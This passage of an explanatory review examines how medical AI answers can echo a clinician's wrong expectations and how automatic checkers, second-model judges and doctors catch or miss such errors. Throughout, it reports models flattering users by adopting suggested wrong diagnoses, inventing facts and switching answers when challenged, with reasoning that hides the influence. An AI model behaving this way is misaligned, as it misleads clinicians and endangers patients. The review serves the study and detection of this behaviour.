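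Reasoning that never mentions the misleading sentence can still carry its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 examples of such reasoning from the DeepSeek model and cut each one off at various points. They attached the beginning to the same question without the misleading sentence and had the model finish it 30 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more likely the wrong answer became. When the misleading sentence gave invented evidence, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning. When it was a bare assertion, the chance reached 50% only about 70% of the way through, so someone who skimmed the beginning might notice nothing wrong. Models may also settle on ordinary answers late, and the experiment had no comparison that would rule this out.

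*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of influence that a reader could spot. They tested older models on general questions, with wrong suggestions from the user or from a "Stanford professor". Writing out the reasoning usually made models less likely to adopt the suggestion, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. On questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, it adopted the user's wrong answer 17% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 8% when it didn't.

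When models did adopt the suggested answer, the length, sentence structure and tone of their reasoning were much the same as usual. On factual questions, the most common sign was reasoning that supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one. Less often, the models invented facts or miscalculated. On questions of judgement, they mostly gave only the arguments for the suggested side. A diagnosis can involve both kinds of question, so the man's doctor could check whether "reflux" follows from the reasoning and whether the reasoning addresses his sweating.

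Christophe and colleagues read the text themselves and found reasoning models justifying an expert's wrong suggestion, but they did not count how often this happened. They did measure whether it matters where the user is identified as an expert. Models gave way much more when the user's message said "I am a medical expert" than when the standing instructions described the user as one. A hospital that tests a model one way shouldn't assume the result holds for the other.

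### Automatic detectors of influence

A second model can read the reasoning in the doctor's place. Linzmayer and Elhadad used GPT-4.1-mini to spot answers that the misleading sentence had corrupted. When it had an open model's full reasoning and a description of what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. With only the final response, it never caught more than 32%. It did less well when the reasoning didn't mention the misleading sentence, which is when a doctor would most need help. A single planted sentence is probably also easier to detect than a suspicion that runs through a whole referral letter.

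Other scores rate a model instead of a single answer. Christophe and colleagues measure how often a model switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, then subtract an estimate of random switching based on how often it moves to a wrong answer nobody suggested. When a self-described expert made the suggestion, the adjusted score was 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.17 for GPT-5.2 and 0.31 for Mistral Large 3, where 1 would mean always switching to the user's answer. Such a score can help a hospital choose a model, but it can't show whether the answer about the man with chest pain echoes the clinician's expectations.

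Some detectors use the model's internal activity. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the internal features of small open models by function and compared their activity during true and false answers. Their hallucination detector had an average AUROC of 0.68 on a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.84 on one with 9 billion, better than methods that compare repeated answers. Sycophancy disturbed different features, which were more involved in controlling the response than in representing facts, so a detector built for hallucinations may miss a diagnosis that echoes the clinician's expectations. These detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital has if it runs an open model itself but not if its doctors use a commercial chatbot.

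## Tests of checks against guidelines, patient records and other models

Repeating a question won't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, but comparing its answer with a clinical guideline or the patient's record may. Several research groups have built programs that make such comparisons, and some have measured how often the programs are wrong.

### Checking one statement at a time

Most of these programs use a claim-level check, which splits an answer into single statements and compares each with a source. Suppose a model writes about the man with chest pain: "The ECG is normal, which rules out a heart attack, so reflux is the most likely cause." The program separates the three claims in this sentence and searches the source for passages about each. A language model then judges whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or leave it open. If they contradict a claim,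 a model rewrites the answer and the program checks the new version.

The patient's record would show that the ECG was invented. A guideline would contradict the claim that a normal ECG rules out a heart attack, since some heart attacks don't show on the first tracing. But neither source can determine whether reflux is the most likely cause, because that is a judgement about this patient.

### How often a flag marks a real error

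In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a claim-level check on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. 100 of the questions described a patient and 60 asked for facts. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, then the smaller GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and judged each claim against five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers tried four search methods and ran each three times.

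The program flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and the researchers audited every one by hand. Depending on the search method, 44.7–50.6% of the flags marked real errors, so counting every flag as a hallucination would about double the reported number. The table shows what the audit found and how often a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the flag.

| Audit finding | Flags | Second model agreed with the flag |
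|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 234 |
| The claim fits the guideline, so the flag is wrong | 235 | 113 |
| Another source supports the claim and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 21 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 15 |

About two thirds of the real errors were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly. The share of flags that were real errors could be somewhat higher than the audit's figure, because a doctor on the team confirmed the errors judged real but did not review the flags judged wrong.

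The program also missed many errors. The 284 correct flags came from only 59 distinct errors, because several runs often flagged the same one. A single run caught 35.6–41.2% of the 59, and three runs together caught 71–80%. These figures leave out any error that no run flagged. Each run cost less than two cents per question, but repeating it can also add false alarms.

To estimate how many errors the program had accepted, the doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. The sample included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. Three of those were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After adjusting for the overrepresentation of disputed claims in the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7–6.7%).

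At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 claims the program accepted would be wrong. It correctly flagged 284 wrong claims, so by this estimate it caught about 39% of them, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%.

### Agreement between two checkers

GPT-5.4 reviewed 906 of the program's verdicts, made up of the 606 flags and 300 accepted claims. It agreed with 74.2% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The program had flagged 66.9% of these claims and GPT-5.4 rejected 43.5%, so two checkers working at random at those rates would still agree on 47.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

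$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.742 - 0.478}{1 - 0.478} \approx 0.505$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers conventionally call 0.505 moderate. Flagged claims made up a far larger share of the sample than of a typical answer. GPT-5.4 disputed only 11 of the 300 accepted claims, so the two would agree much more often on typical answers.

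A hospital could act only on claims that both models reject. In this sample, 234 of the 383 claims rejected by both were real errors (61%), compared with 47% of all flags. This approach would have missed the other 50 of the 284 real errors. GPT-5.4 also wrote the original answers, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

### Corrections that introduce errors

After each flag, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, and the program checked it again up to three times. These rewrites fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But the program had also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and the rewrites turned 15 of these into errors. Of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers, the rewrites had introduced 17 (35%).

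Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this counts only claims the program was still flagging at the end and omits every wrong claim it had accepted. Showing the doctor the flag and the guideline passage may therefore be safer than letting a model rewrite the answer automatically.

### Checking against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares text about a patient with the notes in that patient's record. For each statement in the text, the program retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes and judges whether they support it. To validate the program, three clinicians each labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. The reference label for each statement was the majority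 vote or, where needed, the result of further review by other physicians.

On model-written summaries, VeriFact's best version matched the reference standard for 92.7% of sentences, while clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. The researchers suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison favours the program because the reference standard was a majority vote, which cancels out individual errors. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with another clinician.

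Most statements were supported, and the clinicians readily agreed on those. When at least one of the three thought a sentence was contradicted or only partly supported, agreement fell to 31%. It would have been 33% if they had always split two to one, so they were rarely unanimous about such sentences. The reference standard is therefore least certain for the statements that are most important to catch.

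VeriFact did less well on summaries written by doctors, who had drawn on conversations and notes missing from the record. It matched the reference standard about 79% of the time, even when it only had to judge whether the record supported a statement. If the man's doctor adds "he looked grey" to an AI-written summary, such a program may flag the addition just because nobody had recorded it before.

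In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) organised each patient's record into a network linking diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. Their program grades each sentence from E1 (explicit support) to E4 (direct contradiction). They tested it on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients' discharge summaries, where a model had planted errors such as replacing "pneumonia" with "tuberculosis". The program caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct.

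Errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones. In 25 summaries by a medical model called Meditron-7B, CuraView flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of the errors as invented facts, the type it identified worst in the test with planted errors. Its F1 score in that test was 0.11 for invented facts and 0.28 for wrong diagnoses. F1 combines precision with the share of errors found, and a perfect score is 1. No clinician checked the 45 flags, so some may be false alarms.

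One planted error changed "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" and added a previous heart attack. CuraView caught the heart attack but missed "severe", because the record contained nothing to compare it with. It also wrongly flagged a sentence about intravenous fluids. The discharge instructions implied that the patient had received them, but the list of procedures didn't include them.

These programs also treat the record as true. Suppose a colleague copies the front desk's "?reflux" into a later note as "history of reflux", and a model then writes "known reflux". The model passes the check, although nobody has confirmed the diagnosis. Chung and colleagues warn that a mistake can remain in old notes after doctors have corrected it in newer ones, and their program may still retrieve the old note as evidence.

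A program also has to allow for sound inferences that the record doesn't state. CuraView counts long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, as weak support for "the patient has diabetes". The revised judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* first looks for a direct statement or a synonym. If it finds neither, it checks whether a clinician could reasonably infer the claim, and labels it a hallucination only if a clinician couldn't.

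That works well for clinical notes, but it doesn't help much against echoes. For the man with chest pain, a strict judge would flag both "reflux" and "heart attack" because his record confirms neither, while a lenient judge would accept both as reasonable inferences. Either way, the doctor wouldn't learn which diagnosis the model would have ranked first without the remark.

### Asking a second model to judge

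Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe CHECK, which combines a database check with a statistical detector. They report that CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3% on 1,500 questions about clinical trials. But the drop came from giving the model a structured summary of each trial instead of only its title.

The judge that counted the hallucinations was also Llama 3.3 70B. It compared the answers with a database of the same kind of summaries, which Llama had also written from the trial records. The 0.3% figure therefore mostly shows that the model can answer questions about a text it is given. If a summary was wrong, the answer could repeat the mistake and the judge could accept it as correct.

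CHECK's statistical detector measures how well five models can predict the wording of an answer. If their predictions are uncertain or differ widely, the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions, although the labels came from the Llama judge. Its scores also tracked GPT-4o's accuracy on US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o got more than 96% right among the 30% of questions with the lowest hallucination scores, and 70–87% right among the 40% with the highest.

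Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used a small independent model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score diagnoses that older models had suggested for 392 published cases. They gave it each case and measured how easily it could predict the name of each suggested diagnosis. The correct diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one on 88–91% of the lists that could be compared, but it did not reliably beat the strongest wrong one. The overall AUROC was 0.67.

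For the man with chest pain, such a score might rank a heart attack above gout, but his doctor needs to know whether to rank it above reflux. The method's one advantage against echoes is that the scoring model isn't given the doctor's opinion. A larger model might do better.

Some systems have several copies of a model discuss a case. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared single models with three such arrangements: a panel of specialists, a debate, and a hierarchy in which later agents revise earlier answers. The groups did the task better than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination in their written reasoning clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, across the three other models. Using seven agents instead of three made little difference.

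The model that wrote the final answer mattered more. When a group of small Llama models answered exam questions, 14.8% of their claims contradicted the reference material. The rate fell to 4.4% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer, but it was 4.2% when GPT-5.4-mini worked alone. Jang and colleagues also showed each model its own flagged errors. GPT-5.4-mini then made 53% fewer factual contradictions, while the small Llama model did not measurably improve. A hospital therefore can't assume that its model will correct the errors a checker flags.

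### How far different models share errors

Further evidence that different models share errors comes from outside medicine. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1–0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

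Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found that one from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The two have no publicly stated connection.

Models that read medical images seem to vary more. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six on 856 chest X-rays. Correlations between pairs of models' hallucinations ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and averaged 0.46, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example of two overlapping checks.

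Wang and Li also combined the six models by vote. The table shows the results as they required more models to report a finding before accepting it.

| Models that must report a finding | Fabrication rate | Share of real findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

Voting removed most of the fabricated findings, but it also discarded many real ones. Giving better-calibrated models more weight eased the trade-off, with 9.9% fabricated and 35.8% missed. Individual models already tended to overlook rare findings, and missed a collapsed lung 71% of the time. A vote on the man's diagnoses could discard a tear in the aorta, as could the majority filter on repeated answers. Tools that turn agreement among models into a traffic-light signal could show green even when a real finding has been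 discarded.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

A program that checks only the statements in an answer can't detect omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Whether omissions outnumber errors depends on the task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found that eight models omitted 33.4% of the necessary decisions during the initial work-up and got 0.3% wrong. In staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong.

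Simply asking a second model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one known fact from some consultation notes and added or altered a fact in others. Eight versions of an AI judge then scored the flawed and intact notes. Depending on the version, the judge scored the intact note higher 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. A yes-or-no judge told to look for omissions as well flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact ones.

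The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A program that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The judge still missed most omissions, especially if the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The lead author works at Composo, which runs an AI judge of its own, but the team has released the test notes and all the judgements, so others can repeat the comparison.

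Because many facts in a long hospital record don't matter, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors would include in their own summaries. Their program picks the 100 most important sentences and has a language model check whether the AI's summary covers them, which takes less than 20 seconds. Two clinicians reviewed the program's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged which facts were important. Because the program learns from doctors' summaries, it may learn to ignore whatever doctors habitually leave out.

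None of these experiments tested whether a check could detect a clinician's influence on a diagnosis. An echo can easily pass a claim-level check. Suppose the model writes: "The pain is burning and followed a heavy meal. Reflux commonly causes burning pain after meals. Reflux is the most likely diagnosis." The record supports the description of the pain, and a guideline would support the statement about what reflux commonly causes. The program that Masimov and colleagues tested wouldn't check the diagnosis, because it automatically treats inferences about an individual patient as unverifiable. The answer would pass, although it mentions neither the man's sweating nor a heart attack.

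Checking the answer for each of the man's findings would reveal that the model had ignored the sweating. It wouldn't reveal that the model had left out heart attack, because nobody has written that diagnosis in his record yet. To catch that omission, the doctor would need a list of possible diagnoses from another source, such as a blind query or a standard list of dangerous causes of chest pain.

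## Trials of whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

An AI answer that echoes the doctor's diagnosis can pass an automatic check, so the doctor who reads it is often the last safeguard. Several research groups have tested doctors in this role by giving them patient cases with AI advice, some of it wrong.

### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional sources and a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

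Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

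These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by advice they didn't read, so the drop among those who did may have been nearer 40 points.

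The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether receiving three good recommendations and three bad ones was worse than receiving none.

Medical students had similar trouble after a shorter introduction. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on the limits of AI, then ranked diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so they could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether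 it had helped.

### A benchmark figure and a traffic light

The Pakistani researchers then tried adding a warning to the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, again with errors planted in three. The advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and the physicians could again choose whether to read it. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

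According to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of the three ratings sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and give a red light, while three ratings of 95% would give an orange one. A single rating of 99% prevents a green light, so a lot of correct advice would probably be marked orange too.

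Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or very small.

The benchmark figure and the light always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The figure was the same for every case and may have made physicians more cautious in general. The light could have directed them to the flawed recommendations, or any coloured warning might have made them read more carefully, even one unrelated to the quality of the advice. Separating these effects would require one group that sees only the figure, one that sees only the light, and one that sees lights in random colours. The overall score also doesn't show whether orange lights led physicians to reject some good advice.

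The second trial can't show how much of the harm remained despite the signals, because all its participants received flawed recommendations. It also used a different model and different advice from the first trial, so its result doesn't establish that the signals undid about half of the first trial's 14-point loss.

The light may also work better on planted errors than on errors a model makes unprompted. GPT-5.1 rated advice that ChatGPT-5.1 had written and the researchers had then altered, so GPT-5.1 might well not have made the planted errors itself. When a model makes its own mistake, the rating models may make the same one and approve the advice. Such a light could perhaps catch advice that echoes the doctor's opinion if the rating models were given the patient's findings but not that opinion. This trial couldn't test that, because the researchers had prepared all the advice in advance.

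There is less evidence on plain warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made lay people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. Doctors may respond differently, especially after seeing the same warning hundreds of times.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

A hospital could also have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared this order with seeing the AI's diagnosis first, in a study of 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

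In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing its analysis with theirs. In both groups, the model could produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss it before giving a final answer.

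| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% | (not timed separately) |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | (not applicable) |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1–16). The 57-second difference in time was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six AI-second physicians who had not followed the procedure.

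The 75% baseline came from the AI-second group's first answers. Those physicians then answered each case again after seeing the AI's advice, so some of their 7-point gain may have come from the second attempt. The AI-first group's gain is harder to explain this way, because it was measured against the first answers of different physicians.

Everett and colleagues also compared the AI-second group's decisions on the final diagnosis and next steps before and after the AI's advice. The decisions improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12 (about 8%). Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of a possible four, and the other fell by two. The scores don't show whether the AI gave wrong advice in those cases or the physician misjudged good advice. Yet 96% of the physicians in one group and 97% in the other agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list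 of diagnoses.

This trial included no planted errors, and the AI's answers were usually good, so the physicians had few chances to catch a serious mistake. One physician did catch a minor error. The model's answer described a patient as having a fever, and the physician pointed out that the case didn't mention one. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual fever threshold of 100.4°F. The model then corrected its answer to agree with the physician, but some models readily change their answers when challenged, so that reply alone would not have shown who was right.

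### Why neither order keeps both opinions independent

After the trial, the researchers examined 29 randomly chosen cases from each group to see how often the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 14 of the AI-second cases (48%), where the model had already received those diagnoses, and in one of the AI-first cases (3%). For next steps, there was complete overlap in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two of its own.

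The 3% is surprisingly low, given that physicians in the AI-first group had read the model's list before writing their own and could have copied from it. Perhaps they looked for something the model had missed. The exact gap is uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers chose the comparison after the trial, but its direction fits the results of the much larger paired-prompt experiments by Lopez and colleagues.

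Whether the AI or the doctor answers first, only the first opinion is therefore protected from the other's influence.

Consulting the AI first may be acceptable if the only aim is a good final answer and the AI is more accurate than the doctor. In this trial, the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians working without it, so following its advice was usually wise. Doing so would cause more harm with a weaker AI or with patients unlike those in the test cases.

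The doctor's and the model's opinions can stay independent if the doctor writes down a diagnosis but gives the model only the findings, as in a blind query. A few physicians in the AI-second group did this by mistake when they pasted in the case without their answers. Everett and colleagues counted this as a departure from the procedure and did not report those cases separately.

### When the doctor and the AI are both wrong

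Writing down a diagnosis first doesn't help much if the AI then agrees with it and both are wrong. Rosenbacke (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 11 physicians and data on ten children who had had ear infections. The physicians ranked seven risk factors, such as breastfeeding and family history, and predicted whether each child would have recurrent infections. They then saw an AI's prediction, followed by an explanation of how it had weighed the factors, and could change their answer after each. The AI was a prediction program rather than a language model, and Rosenbacke set its accuracy at 60%.

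In 24 of the 110 initial judgements, the physician and the AI were both wrong. In these cases, none of the physicians changed their answer after seeing the AI's, and only one did after seeing the explanation. One physician said they don't change an answer when they are already correct.

Keeping an answer that the AI agrees with is reasonable, but the physicians were mistaken to treat the agreement as settling the matter. Of their 110 initial judgements, 55 (50%) were right. Of the 59 that the AI agreed with, 35 (59%) were right, so agreement justified only a small increase in confidence. The physicians couldn't have known this, because Rosenbacke had told them to assume that the program had been rigorously validated.

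A larger dataset gives similar results. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted how 109 clinicians changed their diagnoses of possible skin cancers after seeing an AI's diagnosis with an explanation. The table compares their counts with Rosenbacke's.

| Initial answers | Change by the doctor | Ear infections | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
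| Both wrong | To the correct answer | 1 of 24 (4%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | To the wrong answer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | To the correct answer | 18 of 31 (58%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| Both right | To the wrong answer | 1 of 35 (3%) | 58 of 853 (7%) |

Doctors gave up about half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but they rarely reconsidered when it agreed. Some of the changes in the skin cancer data may be unrelated to the AI. The clinicians saw the same images again at least two weeks later, and even when the AI had agreed with a correct diagnosis, they changed it 7% of the time. The 13% who dropped a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it may therefore include many who judged the image differently the second time.

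The doctors also rejected a lot of good advice. In the skin cancer data, they kept a wrong diagnosis 160 times when the AI was right, and gave up a correct one 64 times when the AI was wrong. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* argues that rejecting good advice is the bigger problem. But the comparison depends on the AI's accuracy, because a more accurate AI gives doctors more chances to reject good advice and fewer to accept bad advice.

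The 15 most accurate clinicians made 26 errors in 205 diagnoses on their own and 38 with the AI. They may have abandoned correct diagnoses to follow wrong advice. But if the researchers picked them for their unaided scores on the same images, some had probably been lucky the first time and would have done worse on a second attempt even without the AI.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that doctors decide before consulting an AI, but that alone didn't prevent false confirmation in Rosenbacke's study. All 11 physicians had committed to an answer and ranked the risk factors, a step meant to make them think more carefully. Because the study had no group without this step, it can't show whether the step helped. Rosenbacke suggests that it may have reduced blind trust while making the physicians more attached to their first answers.

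The study was also very small. The AI was wrong about only four children, and nine of the 24 false confirmations concerned just one of them. The program wasn't given the physicians' answers, so it couldn't echo them as a language model can.

### Whether explanations help doctors spot mistakes

In Rosenbacke's study, explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive more than they helped physicians distinguish good advice from bad. After seeing the AI's answers, physicians kept 22 mistakes where the AI was right and 14 correct answers where it was wrong. The explanations then led them to correct 9 of those mistakes and give up 4 of those correct answers. One physician changed six answers after reading the explanations, three for the better and three for the worse. The physicians generally said the explanations increased their trust.

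In the skin cancer data, explanations made little difference to how often clinicians rejected correct advice. Among the 359 cases where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right, the clinician stayed wrong in 170 after seeing only the AI's answer, and in 160 after also seeing an explanation.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation for an AI's diagnoses. Each of 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, along with diagnoses from an image-reading program that was right about 79% of the time. None of the program's errors were planted. Physicians saw the diagnosis and the program's confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The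 AI's diagnosis came before the physician's own in half of the design and after it in the other half.

The AI's help raised the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Wrong diagnoses from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted its errors. But the physicians were right about only one image in nine without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score.

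An older pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, supports this reading. General practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI results. When these results were wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. The share could not have fallen that far in the newer study, where it started at 11.5%.

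MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. In the data from Xu and colleagues, written explanations were the least helpful, 8.1 points below the prediction alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. However, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Doctors who recognize when their diagnosis may be wrong are more likely to order another test.

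Showing the AI's diagnosis first mattered more with written explanations than with the other kinds. With written explanations, it increased the share of physicians whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. Each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so that is roughly four people. The measure is also crude. It counts physicians as deferential if they got none of the images right on which the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential about three times in four.

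Written explanations had a clearer effect in a separate experiment, in which 623 lay people had to distinguish skin cancer from harmless moles. A correct AI answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 with a written one. A wrong answer lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 with a written one. Similar images also increased both effects, to a gain of 10.9 points and a loss of 17.0, even though people could compare the images for themselves.

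Links to sources might work better for doctors, since a link to the record would let the man's doctor see that nobody had done an ECG, but none of these trials tested such links. A link only helps if the doctor opens it and reads the passage, and *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) notes that people often accept an AI's decision without proper verification. The paper also points to mixed results on whether explanations help clinicians.

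### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planting errors lets researchers give every doctor the same mistake and compare the results with those for unaltered advice. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one a model makes itself. If a researcher changes "heart attack" to "reflux" in an otherwise sound analysis, the remaining text may still support a heart attack, whereas a model that produces the wrong diagnosis itself will usually give reasons that fit it. Errors in half the cases, as in both Pakistani trials, may also make doctors more watchful once they find the first one. In a clinic where only one answer in 20 is wrong, doctors may stop checking for errors.

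Researchers can also make planted errors hard to spot. The registry entry for the first Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes its errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

The effect of wrong advice also depends on which cases it falls on. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would get right, so the wrong advice can lower accuracy a lot. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted false alarms on eight chest X-rays raised the radiologists' own false-alarm rate from 51% to between 80% and 86%. A model's natural errors are more likely to fall on difficult cases, which many doctors would have got wrong without it. Wrong advice then lowers the doctors' scores less, but they are also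 less able to recognise it as wrong.

Most importantly, the researchers planted these errors without knowing what each doctor suspected. Doctors have a reason to look again when wrong advice contradicts their diagnosis, but not when the advice echoes it. The Pakistani trials are therefore better evidence of whether doctors resist wrong advice than of whether they notice a false confirmation. To test whether they notice, researchers could have doctors record a diagnosis, then randomly give them either the answer the model produces without seeing that diagnosis or the one it produces after reading it. Comparing how many wrong diagnoses the doctors corrected in each group would show how much harm the echo does.

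## Experiments and measurements under time pressure

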